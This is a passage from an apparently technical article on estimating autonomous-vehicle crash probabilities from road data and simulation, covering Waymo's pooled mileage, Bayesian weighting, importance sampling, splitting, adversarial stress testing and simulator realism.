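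Even the federal reports have become less useful for comparing minor crashes. Since June 2025, the order has required a report of a damage-only crash if the damage exceeds $1,000, the crash involved a single vehicle, or the driverless car hit something. Human crash records don't follow this rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its rate of damage-only crashes with that of human drivers. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), IIHS says the country's patchwork of safety data makes accurate comparisons difficult. IIHS researchers recommend that every operator report its mileage by month and location, and whether anyone was supervising the car.

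### New software and old miles

All the calculations so far treat the car's crash rate as constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software, and its 271 million miles come from many versions. If two versions have rates λ₁ and λ₂ and drive n₁ and n₂ miles, pooling them gives an average,

(n₁λ₁ + n₂λ₂)/(n₁ + n₂),

which can be far from the rate of the version now on the road. Suppose older versions drove 250 million miles with one serious crash per 100 million. A new release then introduces a fault that makes serious crashes ten times as frequent, and drives 20 million miles, about five weeks' work for the fleet. The expected pooled rate is only 1.7 per 100 million, well below the human benchmark of 21. There is also a 14 percent chance that the new release has had no serious crash at all by then.

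Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool data across versions, and even across manufacturers, when they study devices such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo judges new releases by a separate internal process before they go on the road, and then uses the crash record to check that process. Pooled data are reasonable for estimating how many crashes the fleet has prevented so far, but they are weaker evidence about the next release, particularly if it runs on a new vehicle or in a new city.

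For common crashes, we can check whether recent software is worse. Subtracting the hub's December figures from its June figures leaves about 61 injury crashes in the last 100 million miles, or 0.61 per million, compared with 0.71 before. The interval for the recent rate, 0.46 to 0.78, includes the earlier rate, so the drop isn't clear proof of improvement, though there is no sign that the software got worse. The same check doesn't work for deaths, because even at the human rate, a release that drives 20 million miles before it is replaced would be involved in an average of only 0.4 fatal crashes.

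Bayesian methods offer a compromise between pooling all the old miles and discarding them. They start from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each crash rate is before the new data arrive. For crash rates, the prior is usually a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After k crashes in n miles, the parameters become a + k and b + n, so a acts as a count of earlier crashes and b as a count of earlier miles. With a = 1, b = 0 and no crashes, the 95 percent upper bound is 3/n, the same as in the rule of three.

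We can carry over evidence from earlier versions by multiplying it by a weight w between 0 and 1. If those versions had k₀ crashes in n₀ miles, the prior for the new version has a = 1 + wk₀ and b = wn₀. The table applies this to Waymo's three serious crashes in 271 million miles, followed by a hypothetical new release that drives 20 million miles without a serious crash.

| Weight on the old miles | 95% upper bound, serious crashes per 100 million miles |
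|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2.7 |

The upper bound varies by a factor of more than five depending on the weight, and 20 million miles without a serious crash provide little evidence about which weight is right. The engineers have to choose it by judging how similar the versions are. The weight should be close to 1 for a release that corrects the map at three junctions, but much lower if the driving policy has been retrained, because adjusting a neural network to fix its behaviour at flooded roads can also change how it behaves around cyclists.

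If the old miles get too much weight, they hide evidence that the new release is more dangerous. Suppose the new release has a true rate of ten serious crashes per 100 million miles and has two in its first 20 million, the expected number at that rate. With a weight of 1, the upper bound rises only from 2.7 to 3.6, well below the true rate, but with a weight of 0.1 it rises to 14.

It is better to state explicitly how likely the release is to have introduced a fault. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that an update has raised the rate to ten per 100 million miles, and a 90 percent chance that the old rate is unchanged. After 20 million miles without a serious crash, the probability of a fault falls to just under 2 percent. After two serious crashes over the same distance, it rises to about 60 percent, which is a good reason to stop the cars. But if the engineers had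 been confident enough to start at 0.1 percent, the same two crashes would raise the probability to only 1.4 percent.

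## How can simulation estimate the probability with fewer trials?

In a simulator, engineers can run a new release through millions of episodes before it carries a passenger, so they don't have to decide how much weight to give miles driven by older versions. The simplest estimate of the catastrophe probability p is the share of N randomly drawn episodes that end in a catastrophic state. The relative error of this plain sampling is about 1/√(pN), so reducing it to 10 percent takes about 100/p episodes.

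At p = 10⁻⁷, plain sampling takes a billion runs. If each run covers 30 seconds of driving and the simulator is 100 times faster than real time, one computer needs 9.5 years and a thousand computers need three and a half days. A company could afford that occasionally, but simulators that render camera images are slower. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) found in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that runs with a camera-based policy took about 15 times as long as runs without one, which would turn three and a half days into seven weeks. Engineers would also have to repeat the test for every release. Rare-event simulation methods estimate very small probabilities with far fewer runs.

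### Importance sampling

Most of these methods use importance sampling, which means drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and weighting each result to correct for it. Let g(x) be the probability density with which situation x occurs naturally, and q(x) the density from which the engineer chooses to draw. As before, c(x) is 1 if the run ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Then

p = ∫ c(x) g(x) dx = ∫ c(x) [g(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

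The right-hand side is the mean of c(x) multiplied by the weight w(x) = g(x)/q(x), over situations drawn from q. The estimate from N runs is therefore

p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) c(xᵢ).

If the engineer simulates a situation a thousand times more often than it would naturally occur, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as q, the distribution the engineer samples from, gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

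Suppose a single random disturbance x, such as a gust of wind from the left, follows a standard normal distribution, and the car crashes whenever x exceeds 5. The probability of a crash is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and plain sampling needs about 350 million runs for a 10 percent error. Now draw x from a normal distribution centred on 5 instead. About half of the runs end in a crash, and each crash has the weight

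w(x) = e^(12.5 − 5x).

A crash at x = 5 counts as 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and a crash at x = 6 counts as 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The mean of the squared results is e²⁵ × P(Z > 10), where Z is a standard normal variable. This equals 5.49 × 10⁻¹³, or 6.68p². Subtracting p² gives a variance of 5.68p², so the relative error after N runs is √(5.68/N), and about 570 runs reduce it to 10 percent. Ordinary simulation would need more than 600,000 times as many runs for the same error.

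The draws don't have to be centred on exactly the right value. Centring them on 3 takes about 6,000 runs, because most of the runs don't crash. Centring them on 8 takes about 46,000, because most of the draws fall far beyond 5, where disturbances almost never occur naturally, and the few near 5 have very large weights.

Suppose the car also crashes when x is below −5, an equally strong gust from the right. The true probability doubles to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. A draw from the distribution centred on 5 falls below −5 with probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, so 570 runs will not include one. The estimate stays at about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, and the error estimated from the spread of the results is still 10 percent. A million runs would reduce that estimated error to 0.24 percent, but the probability estimate would still be half the true value. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because a crash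 at −5 would have a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁶, but such a crash is too rare to be drawn in practice.

Drawing half the runs around 5 and half around −5 solves the problem, and about 570 runs in total again give a 10 percent error. But the engineer has to know that there are two regions.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports the same error in an experiment that estimated how often random pushes topple an inverted pendulum. The pendulum can fall left or right, and a controller tries to keep it upright. The true probability was about 2 × 10⁻⁵. With one learned sampling distribution, the estimates were on average 51 percent too low, but their standard deviation across ten trials was only 2 percentage points, so an engineer who repeated the analysis would have had good reason to trust the wrong answer. With two distributions,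 each of which could specialise in one direction, the estimates were on average 4 percent too low.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

In a realistic simulator, nobody knows in advance which situations correspond to x > 5. Uesato and colleagues used the agent's own training to teach a network to recognise them. They tested one reinforcement-learning agent that drove alone around randomly shaped tracks in a racing simulator, and another that kept a simulated humanoid standing. Five trained versions of the driver hit the wall at rates from once in 200 episodes to once in 2,700. The median version of the humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Its training had taken about 300,000 episodes, so a plain test of that length would produce only two or three falls, too few for a network to learn what causes them.

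Earlier versions of the agent fail much more often. During training, the researchers recorded the starting situation of each episode, how far training had progressed, how much random exploration the algorithm was adding to the actions, and whether the agent failed. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed constantly. Without running any new episodes, they then trained a network on the rest to predict h(x), the probability that the agent fails from starting situation x.

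To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeated this until the agent crashed. For the humanoid, they drew 10,000 starting poses each time. Evaluating the network takes almost no computation compared with running the simulator, so screening and discarding 999 tracks adds little to the total.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
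|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to find a failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median episodes with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Saving in time, including training the predictor | 27 times | 61 times |

Estimating p requires a different way of choosing situations. Uesato and colleagues drew a situation at random, kept it with probability √h(x) and ran the agent only on those they kept. Each failure then has a weight proportional to 1/√h(x). The square root comes from minimising the mean of the squared weighted results,

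∫ g(x)² h(x)/q(x) dx,

which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to g(x)√h(x).

Using the square root of the crash probability, rather than the probability itself, can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an oncoming driver ignores the turning car on 1 percent of trips, and the policy crashes on one in 100 of those trips and one in a million of the others. The overall crash probability p is then 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and plain sampling needs 990,000 runs for a 10 percent error. Sampling by the square root splits the runs about equally between the two kinds of trip and needs 39,000. Sampling in proportion to the crash probability itself puts 99 percent of the runs in the dangerous group and needs as many runs as plain sampling. A crash on an ordinary trip then has 10,000 times the weight of a crash in the dangerous group, so the estimate jumps whenever one occurs.

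With the square-root method, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes to get within a factor of three of the true probability 95 percent of the time, compared with 11,000 for plain sampling. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while estimating the probability requires sampling every kind of failure in roughly the right proportion. The method also controls only how an episode starts, so randomness later in the episode still adds noise to the estimate.

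The researchers also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Plain sampling found no falls in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen using the weighted estimates fell less than a third as often as the one plain sampling would have selected. The failure probability rose and fell as training continued, whereas average reward usually climbs fairly steadily, so the latest version of a policy may have the highest average reward without being the safest.

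The approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar situations. In the simplest case, the failure probability is a(x) × b, where a(x) is the difficulty of the situation and b is the weakness of the agent. An earlier version of the agent that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn a(x). A wrong value of b does no harm, because multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change which situations rank as most dangerous.

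If the earlier versions hit the wall on tight bends, but the final version handles bends well and loses control on long straights, the predictor will rate the straights as safe. Few runs will test them, so the estimate will usually be too low, as it was when the sampling ignored the region below −5. The researchers also tried a simpler method, and its results show how an agent's failures can change during training. They restarted the humanoid from the situations in which it had fallen during training. In one of the five cases, it no longer fell in any of those situations, though it could still fall in others.

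Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million plain driving episodes and 20 million plain humanoid episodes, and the assumption held well enough in both tests. But this check is possible only when failures are common enough for plain sampling to measure. They suggest running plain sampling alongside the predictor and using the plain estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of simulation. This protects against wasted effort, but if p is 10⁻⁹, plain sampling will find no failures and the engineers will have to rely on the predictor.

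### Moving towards danger in stages

Other methods need a graded measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during an episode, instead of weaker agents. **Cross-entropy search** starts with the natural distribution of situations. Engineers run a batch of episodes and select the most dangerous few percent. They fit a new distribution to these, using importance weights to correct for how they drew the batch, and draw the next batch from it. After many rounds, most of the draws are dangerous, and engineers estimate the probability from a final set of weighted runs.

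O'Kelly and colleagues applied this to a simulated two-kilometre stretch of motorway in California, with five other cars whose behaviour imitated recorded traffic. The search could change those cars' starting positions and speeds, and 404 parameters of the network that drove them. The search learned to box in the car under test and to make the cars behind it about 20 percent faster. The resulting distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The researchers counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a fraction of a second, so not all of these events were crashes. They measured this time from the centre of the car, which made the search favour sideswipes over rear-end collisions.

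The savings depend on whether we count the runs used in the search. For a policy trained by imitation and without a camera, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the rarest event, with a standard error of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the same number of plain runs. But the cross-entropy search had already used 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. If all 600,000 runs had been plain ones, the standard error would have been about 0.45 × 10⁻⁵, half that of the weighted estimate. For the camera-based policy, the search took only 20,000 runs, and even counting these, the method needed fewer runs than plain simulation for the same precision.

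The gain is modest partly because there are many parameters. Suppose that in the wind example the engineer also shifts 20 other disturbances by half a standard deviation each, none of which affects whether the car crashes. Every shift makes the weights more variable, and together the shifts multiply the mean squared result by e⁵, or about 148. The number of runs needed rises from 570 to about 99,000. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore kept the search close to the natural distribution, which makes the weights more stable but limits how often dangerous events can appear.

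**Multilevel splitting** expresses one very small probability as a product of several larger ones. Suppose engineers set six levels of closeness to another car, the last of which is contact, so that a tenth of all episodes reach the first level and a tenth of those that reach each level also reach the next. The probability of a collision is then p = 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. The engineers run N episodes, keep the tenth that came closest and copy these until there are N again. They then change each copy slightly, rejecting any change that moves it back across the level, and repeat this for the next level.

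If the copies were independent, the relative variance of each estimated share would be 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N, and the six variances would add up to 54/N. Reducing the error to 10 percent would take 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. For p = 10⁻⁹, the same calculation gives about 73,000. The number of runs grows with the square of the logarithm of p instead of with 1/p. In practice, the copies resemble their originals, so the engineers have to change each one several times, and every change requires another run.

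*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) treats splitting as a special case of a more general method. **Neural bridge sampling** replaces the sharp levels with a gradually increasing penalty on safe episodes. It also moves the samples using the gradient of the safety measure, which is the direction in which a small change makes the episode more dangerous. At each stage, the researchers estimate how much probability remains by comparing the samples before and after the move. The comparison works best when the two sets overlap, so they train a network that transforms both into roughly the same shape.

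They gave each method the same number of runs per problem (50,000 to 100,000) and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the typical relative error, calculated from their mean squared errors.

| Problem | True probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
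| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing policy AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing policy WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did well on the rockets but was worse than plain sampling for the car on the hill, where the failures lie in a thin, irregular region that is hard to explore by small changes. On the racing policies, neural bridge sampling reduced the variance by a factor of five to eight, as much as running five to eight times as many plain episodes would. In theory, the reduction should be larger at lower probabilities, but the researchers could compare the methods only on problems where they could also measure the true value by brute force.

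AttentionAgentRacer had a slightly higher average reward than the other racing policy, 903 compared with 899, but it was more than twice as likely to get an extremely low score, which counted as failure in this test. In the hill problem, other researchers had formally verified that the controller succeeds from every position in a given range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed about once in 60,000 episodes. The proof covered only the conditions that the verifiers had listed, which is the weakness of the worst-case criterion described earlier.

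### Choosing the disturbance at every step

A dangerous situation often develops over several seconds, for example when another driver speeds up just as the car begins to turn. To reproduce such situations, engineers can train a second policy that chooses the disturbances at every step based on the current state. They then calculate the episode's weight by dividing the natural probability of each disturbance by the probability with which the second policy chose it, and multiplying these ratios over all the steps. The simulator's physics cancels out, so they don't need a formula for it.

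Corso and colleagues trained such policies for the inverted pendulum. At first they counted the worst fraction of episodes as failures, then tightened the threshold until only real failures counted. With 50,000 runs, their best versions had an average error of 10 or 11 percent, while plain sampling was off by about 100 percent. They measured these errors against an estimate from 5 million plain runs. In one of the two tests, those runs would have included only about 100 failures, so the estimate itself had an error of about 10 percent. Early experiments with many disturbances per step failed, which is a serious limitation for traffic, where several drivers act at once.

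In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested a car turning left at a simulated junction with one other vehicle. The turning car followed its lane at constant speed, and the second policy, the adversary, drove the other vehicle. The true crash probability was 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, so plain sampling would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash. After about 1,000 episodes, the trained adversary caused a crash three times out of four, and the average estimate of the crash probability over five repetitions was 2.8 × 10⁻⁶.

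The standard deviation between repetitions was 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, larger than the true probability, so a single repetition indicates the order of magnitude at best. If the errors average out, about 290 repetitions would bring the error down to 10 percent. That would take 290,000 episodes, about 200 times fewer than the 59 million needed with plain sampling.

Xu and colleagues also tried a version of cross-entropy search on the same junction. It produced crashes more often than their own method but estimated a probability close to zero in every repetition. They suspect it concentrated on only some of the ways the cars could crash. They knew the estimate was wrong only because they had measured the true value separately.

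In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues also trained the surrounding vehicles to cause crashes. To get around the curse of rarity, they trained only on critical states, removing those in which no crash was possible and joining the rest together. In testing, the surrounding vehicles behave naturally until a critical moment, and importance weights correct the estimate for what they do then. The team reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, including on physical test tracks where a real car responded to simulated traffic. These gains are much larger than those of O'Kelly and colleagues, probably in part because the method changes only a few manoeuvres per episode, which keeps the weights stable.

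### Finding a failure or estimating its probability

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for a system's most likely failure. At every step, the searching agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so less likely disturbances earn a lower reward. If the episode ends without a collision, the agent receives a large penalty that increases with the smallest distance between the vehicles.

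In the wind example, this search would return a gust of 5, the most likely disturbance that causes a crash. It would return the same gust if the car crashed only in gusts between 5 and 5.001, even though a crash would then be about 190 times less likely. The most likely failure therefore isn't enough to determine the total probability, which also depends on the other disturbances that cause a crash. Corso and colleagues add that such searches may find only one kind of failure.

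In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to the driving software of a commercial driverless truck from Torc Robotics. The planner selects paths by a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them, so it isn't a reinforcement-learning policy, but the search for its failures uses reinforcement learning. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck on a motorway, and the search adds errors to the car's position as the truck perceives it.

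The researchers also tested diffusion-based failure sampling. A diffusion model is a neural network that generates new examples resembling its training data. They started with 500 random sequences of position errors, kept the 30 percent that brought the vehicles closest together, trained the model on these and used it to generate more sequences. Both methods had 1,000 training episodes before the evaluation shown in the table.

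| Method | Evaluation episodes | Share ending in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Adaptive stress testing found collisions far more often, but they followed much the same pattern, and the position errors it used were much less likely than the diffusion model's. The diffusion model found more varied failures, with errors about as likely as those in plain sampling. The researchers attributed five of its nine collisions to the planner and classified the other four as unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough to prevent them.

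None of these percentages is the truck's crash probability. The 94.6 percent is the success rate of an adversary that chooses the errors, and it would be nearly as high for a truck that crashes once in a billion cut-ins as for one that crashes once in ten thousand. Only the plain runs put a bound on the crash probability. There were no collisions in 2,000 of them, so by the rule of three the probability per cut-in is below 0.15 percent with 95 percent confidence, if the simulator's position errors are realistic. To estimate the probability from the other runs, the researchers would need an importance weight for each run, and they don't report any.

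Adaptive stress testing is still useful for fixing the software. Warner and colleagues grouped the collisions it found into three recurring patterns of position error, and each pattern caused collisions again when they replayed it. When they moved the cut-in five metres closer or further away, all 100 episodes in each version ended in a collision. An engineer can use these patterns to see which moments matter most and to check whether a repair works. Without a probability, however, the engineer can't tell how much of the risk the repair removed.

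### Guarantees from a limited number of runs

An importance-sampling estimate is correct on average, but a certificate of safety needs an upper bound that holds for the runs actually made. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove such a bound. They draw a share α of the runs from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the natural distribution. A situation then can't appear at less than 1 − α times its natural rate, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β,

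p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z̄ is the mean of the weighted results and V is their sample variance.

The researchers tested the bound on a simulated car that must brake behind another one. A simple model had identified a set of safe starting positions and speeds by assuming the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared. In the test, it could brake at only 3, so some starts in the set led to a collision. A learned model located these starts near the edge of the set, and the researchers concentrated the sampling there. With N samples, the gap between the bound and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for plain sampling.

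The faster rate helps when the engineer wants a precise answer. For a bound within 1 percent of the true value at 95 percent confidence, plain sampling takes about 27,000/p runs, while the new bound takes about 1,700/p if half the runs are aimed perfectly at the failures.

It helps much less with very rare failures, because the last term doesn't depend on how well the engineer chose the region. With α = 0.5 and 95 percent confidence, that term is about 17/N, so bringing it below 10⁻⁷ takes 170 million runs, even if the weighted estimate is close to zero. Plain sampling can show that p is below 10⁻⁷ with 30 million runs if none of them fails.

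A sharper formula could reduce the 170 million, but not below about 30 million unless the engineers assume something about where failures occur. Suppose one kind of failure lies entirely outside the chosen region and has probability r. Only runs drawn from the natural distribution can reveal it, and it takes about 3/r of them to have a 95 percent chance of including one such failure. In the wind example, discovering that the car also crashes below −5 would take about 10 million plain runs. An engineer who estimates p from 570 runs is relying on knowledge of where the car fails that does not come from the bound.

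## When does a simulated estimate hold on the road?

A simulated estimate also depends on how closely the simulator matches the road. Suppose we sort driving into situations, such as a cut-in on a motorway or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. If situation s occurs f(s) times per mile and the policy enters a catastrophic state in a share q(s) of those cases, the catastrophe rate per mile is

λ = Σₛ f(s) q(s) + u,

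where u is the contribution of situations that the simulator doesn't contain. In simulation, engineers use their own estimates of f and q, and u is zero.

Suppose engineers assume one cut-in per 100 miles in simulation, and the policy crashes in one cut-in out of a million. Cut-ins then contribute 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile. If everything else contributes another 10⁻⁸, the simulated total is 2 × 10⁻⁸. If cut-ins are five times as common on the real road, they contribute 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the true total is 6 × 10⁻⁸, three times the estimate. After enough plain simulation runs to produce 100 crashes, the 95 percent interval is about 1.6 to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. After 10,000 crashes, it is 1.96 to 2.04 × 10⁻⁸. The extra runs make the engineers more confident in the estimate without correcting it. Importance sampling has the same problem, because its weights use the assumed frequencies.

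Engineers can correct this error easily if they keep the results for each situation separate. Ten thousand miles of recorded driving contain about 500 cut-ins, which is enough to measure their frequency to within 9 percent. The engineers can then multiply the cut-in term by five without rerunning any simulations. But if only one cut-in in a thousand is close enough to be dangerous, measuring the frequency of dangerous cut-ins to within 20 percent takes about 2 million miles. Errors in the frequency f and the crash probability q also multiply. If the policy crashes three times as often in real cut-ins as in simulated ones, the cut-in term is 15 times too low rather than five.

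### Models of other road users

O'Kelly and colleagues built a model of human driving from the US Department of Transportation's videos of motorway traffic. Their method trains two neural networks against each other. One drives a simulated car, and the other estimates the probability D that an action came from the recordings. The driving network receives a reward of −log(1 − D) for each action, which is larger when its driving is harder to distinguish from a person's. Because it trains in simulation, it can learn to recover from positions that the recorded drivers never got into. A network that only copies recorded actions handles such positions badly.

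The researchers trained several of these networks and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 parameters in their final layers. Each draw from the distribution produces a slightly different driver. However, some of the variation between the networks comes from chance in training rather than differences between people. The probability of a reckless driver also depends on the tail of the assumed normal distribution, where the recordings provide little evidence.

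The recordings contain no information about how people react to a driverless car, as O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose the starting conditions. All cars began at between 22 and 45 mph, which excludes stationary queues and free-flowing traffic at 65 mph. They write that the estimated probability is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of road conditions and human behaviour can be estimated. If the estimated distribution is wrong, the search can still find dangerous situations, but their estimated probability will be wrong.

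Recorded traffic contains few crashes, so *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds human error to its simulated drivers. At each step, every driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers then scale the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports 2.93 crashes per million miles on a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, compared with 3.00 on Michigan's roads. The rates agree partly because of the fitting, and they concern crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around a car that brakes earlier than they expect.

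The traffic model can greatly change the result. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained purely by self-play collided in 1.0 percent of test scenes when copies of itself drove the other vehicles, and in 2.7 percent when the other vehicles followed recorded human paths. Replayed cars can't react, so they sometimes run into the tested car from behind. The collision rate with those cars was still 2.1 percent when counting only collisions the policy caused.

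### Simulated sensors and vehicle dynamics

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the tests with a digital copy of the car. Neither of the two driving programs they used was trained by reinforcement learning. One was a neural network that steered from camera images and had learned by imitation on real images. The other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path. They also tested mixed reality, in which the real car drives while software inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or off the track.

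| Test | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-sensor program, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulation was too optimistic in two of these tests and too pessimistic in the other. When the depth-sensor program was given the exact positions of the obstacles, it finished every run both in reality and in simulation, so errors in perception had caused its four failures. The samples are very small. If the real and simulated failure rates were equal, a split as uneven as 4 to 0 would occur about one time in 13, and the camera network's 5-to-0 result less than one time in 100.

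More realistic images should reduce this gap. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a neural network that generates the sensor images as the car drives, and reports that it ranks driving policies by number of incidents in the same order as a simulator reconstructed from real recordings. This ranking helps a developer choose between two policies but doesn't establish the crash rate of either, because a simulator in which every policy crashes a tenth as often as it would on the road would produce the same ranking. The comparison was also with another simulator, although the researchers consider it a strong substitute for the recordings.

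Rendered images can be accurate along the recorded path and still mislead once the car leaves it. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested policies that only predicted the car's path from each image, and their predictions matched closely between real and rendered scenes. When one of the policies drove, so that its actions determined the next image, its prediction error became much larger over longer horizons. Simulated crashes mostly happen after the car has left the recorded path, so the images there matter most for the estimate.

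To test vehicle dynamics, Lambertenghi and colleagues sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars. Under the same throttle, the simulated car travelled 30 percent farther than the real one. Its left turns were 45 percent tighter, and its braking distance was 12 percent shorter. These errors mattered less than the sensor errors, partly because a controller that tracks the car's position keeps correcting small deviations. In an emergency stop, the brakes are already at their limit, so the controller cannot brake harder to correct an error.

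The figures for a model car don't carry over to a full-size one, but we can calculate what the same percentage error would do. A simulated car that brakes from 30 mph at 7 metres per second squared stops in 12.8 metres, one metre short of an obstacle. The simulator would record a near miss, but if its braking distance is 12 percent too short, the real car would need 14.6 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 7 mph.

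### How often situations occur

Frequencies change with the place and the hour. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports that the company's cars in San Francisco met 65 percent fewer pedestrians and 85 percent fewer cyclists late at night. If engineers used the overall frequencies to assess a night-time service, they would assume nearly seven times as many cyclists as the cars would meet. They would also underestimate anything more common at night, such as drunk drivers.

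Liu and colleagues took the speeds and distances of cut-ins from 11,701 examples in a public set of recordings. This is a large sample of typical cut-ins, but it would contain only about 12 of the one-in-a-thousand kind. The recordings are short scenes, so they may also not show how many cut-ins a car meets per mile, particularly if someone chose them because they were eventful.

Sensor errors also have frequencies, which Warner and colleagues assumed rather than measured in their tests of the driverless truck. The error in the other vehicle's position along the road had a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2 percent of the distance, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. They treat this as an upper bound that a real sensor must satisfy, and argue that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe. This is reasonable for the size of the errors, but a smaller error that stays in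 the same direction for two seconds could be more dangerous than a larger one that averages out.

### Checking a simulator against the road

After a car crashes on the road, engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator and check whether the same software crashes there too. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds recorded drives as scenes in the CARLA simulator and reports that these scenes reproduce a camera-based driving model's real behavior more closely than ordinary simulation does. Replay is a strict test only while the simulated car stays close to its recorded path. If the car brakes earlier than it did on the road, the driver behind should react, but in the replay that driver just repeats the recorded motion. Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler does not test the simulator in this way, because its results depend on the simulator being right.

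Engineers can also compare the mix of simulated crashes with the mix on the road, as *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) does. This can detect a simulator that produces too large a share of rear-end collisions, but it would miss one that produces ten times too many crashes of every kind.

The quickest way to check a simulated rate is to predict how often minor events will happen and then count them on the road. Waymo's cars had 20 contacts in their first million driverless miles, 18 of them minor. The 95 percent interval for the expected number is 12 to 31, so a simulator that had predicted 40 contacts would have failed the test after a million miles. Nobody reported an injury over the same distance, but that shows only that the injury rate was below about 3 per million miles.

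A simulated estimate holds on the road only if engineers define the event the same way in both places. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020) compared its simulated motorway with a study of 100 instrumented cars, whose drivers had 82 crashes and 761 near crashes, or about nine near crashes per crash. The simulation produced 12 or 13 near crashes per crash, but it had only three crashes. The researchers had also chosen the threshold for a simulated near crash themselves, and they say that a direct comparison isn't possible.

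Realism benchmarks score the simulated traffic directly. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a traffic model receives the start of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of what happens next (*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, 2026). The evaluator then calculates how probable the recorded outcome is, given those versions. The total score runs from 0 to 1 and combines speed, distance to other vehicles, position on the road and other features. In the 2025 edition, collisions have a weight of 0.25 and time to collision has a weight of 0.10 (*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2025).

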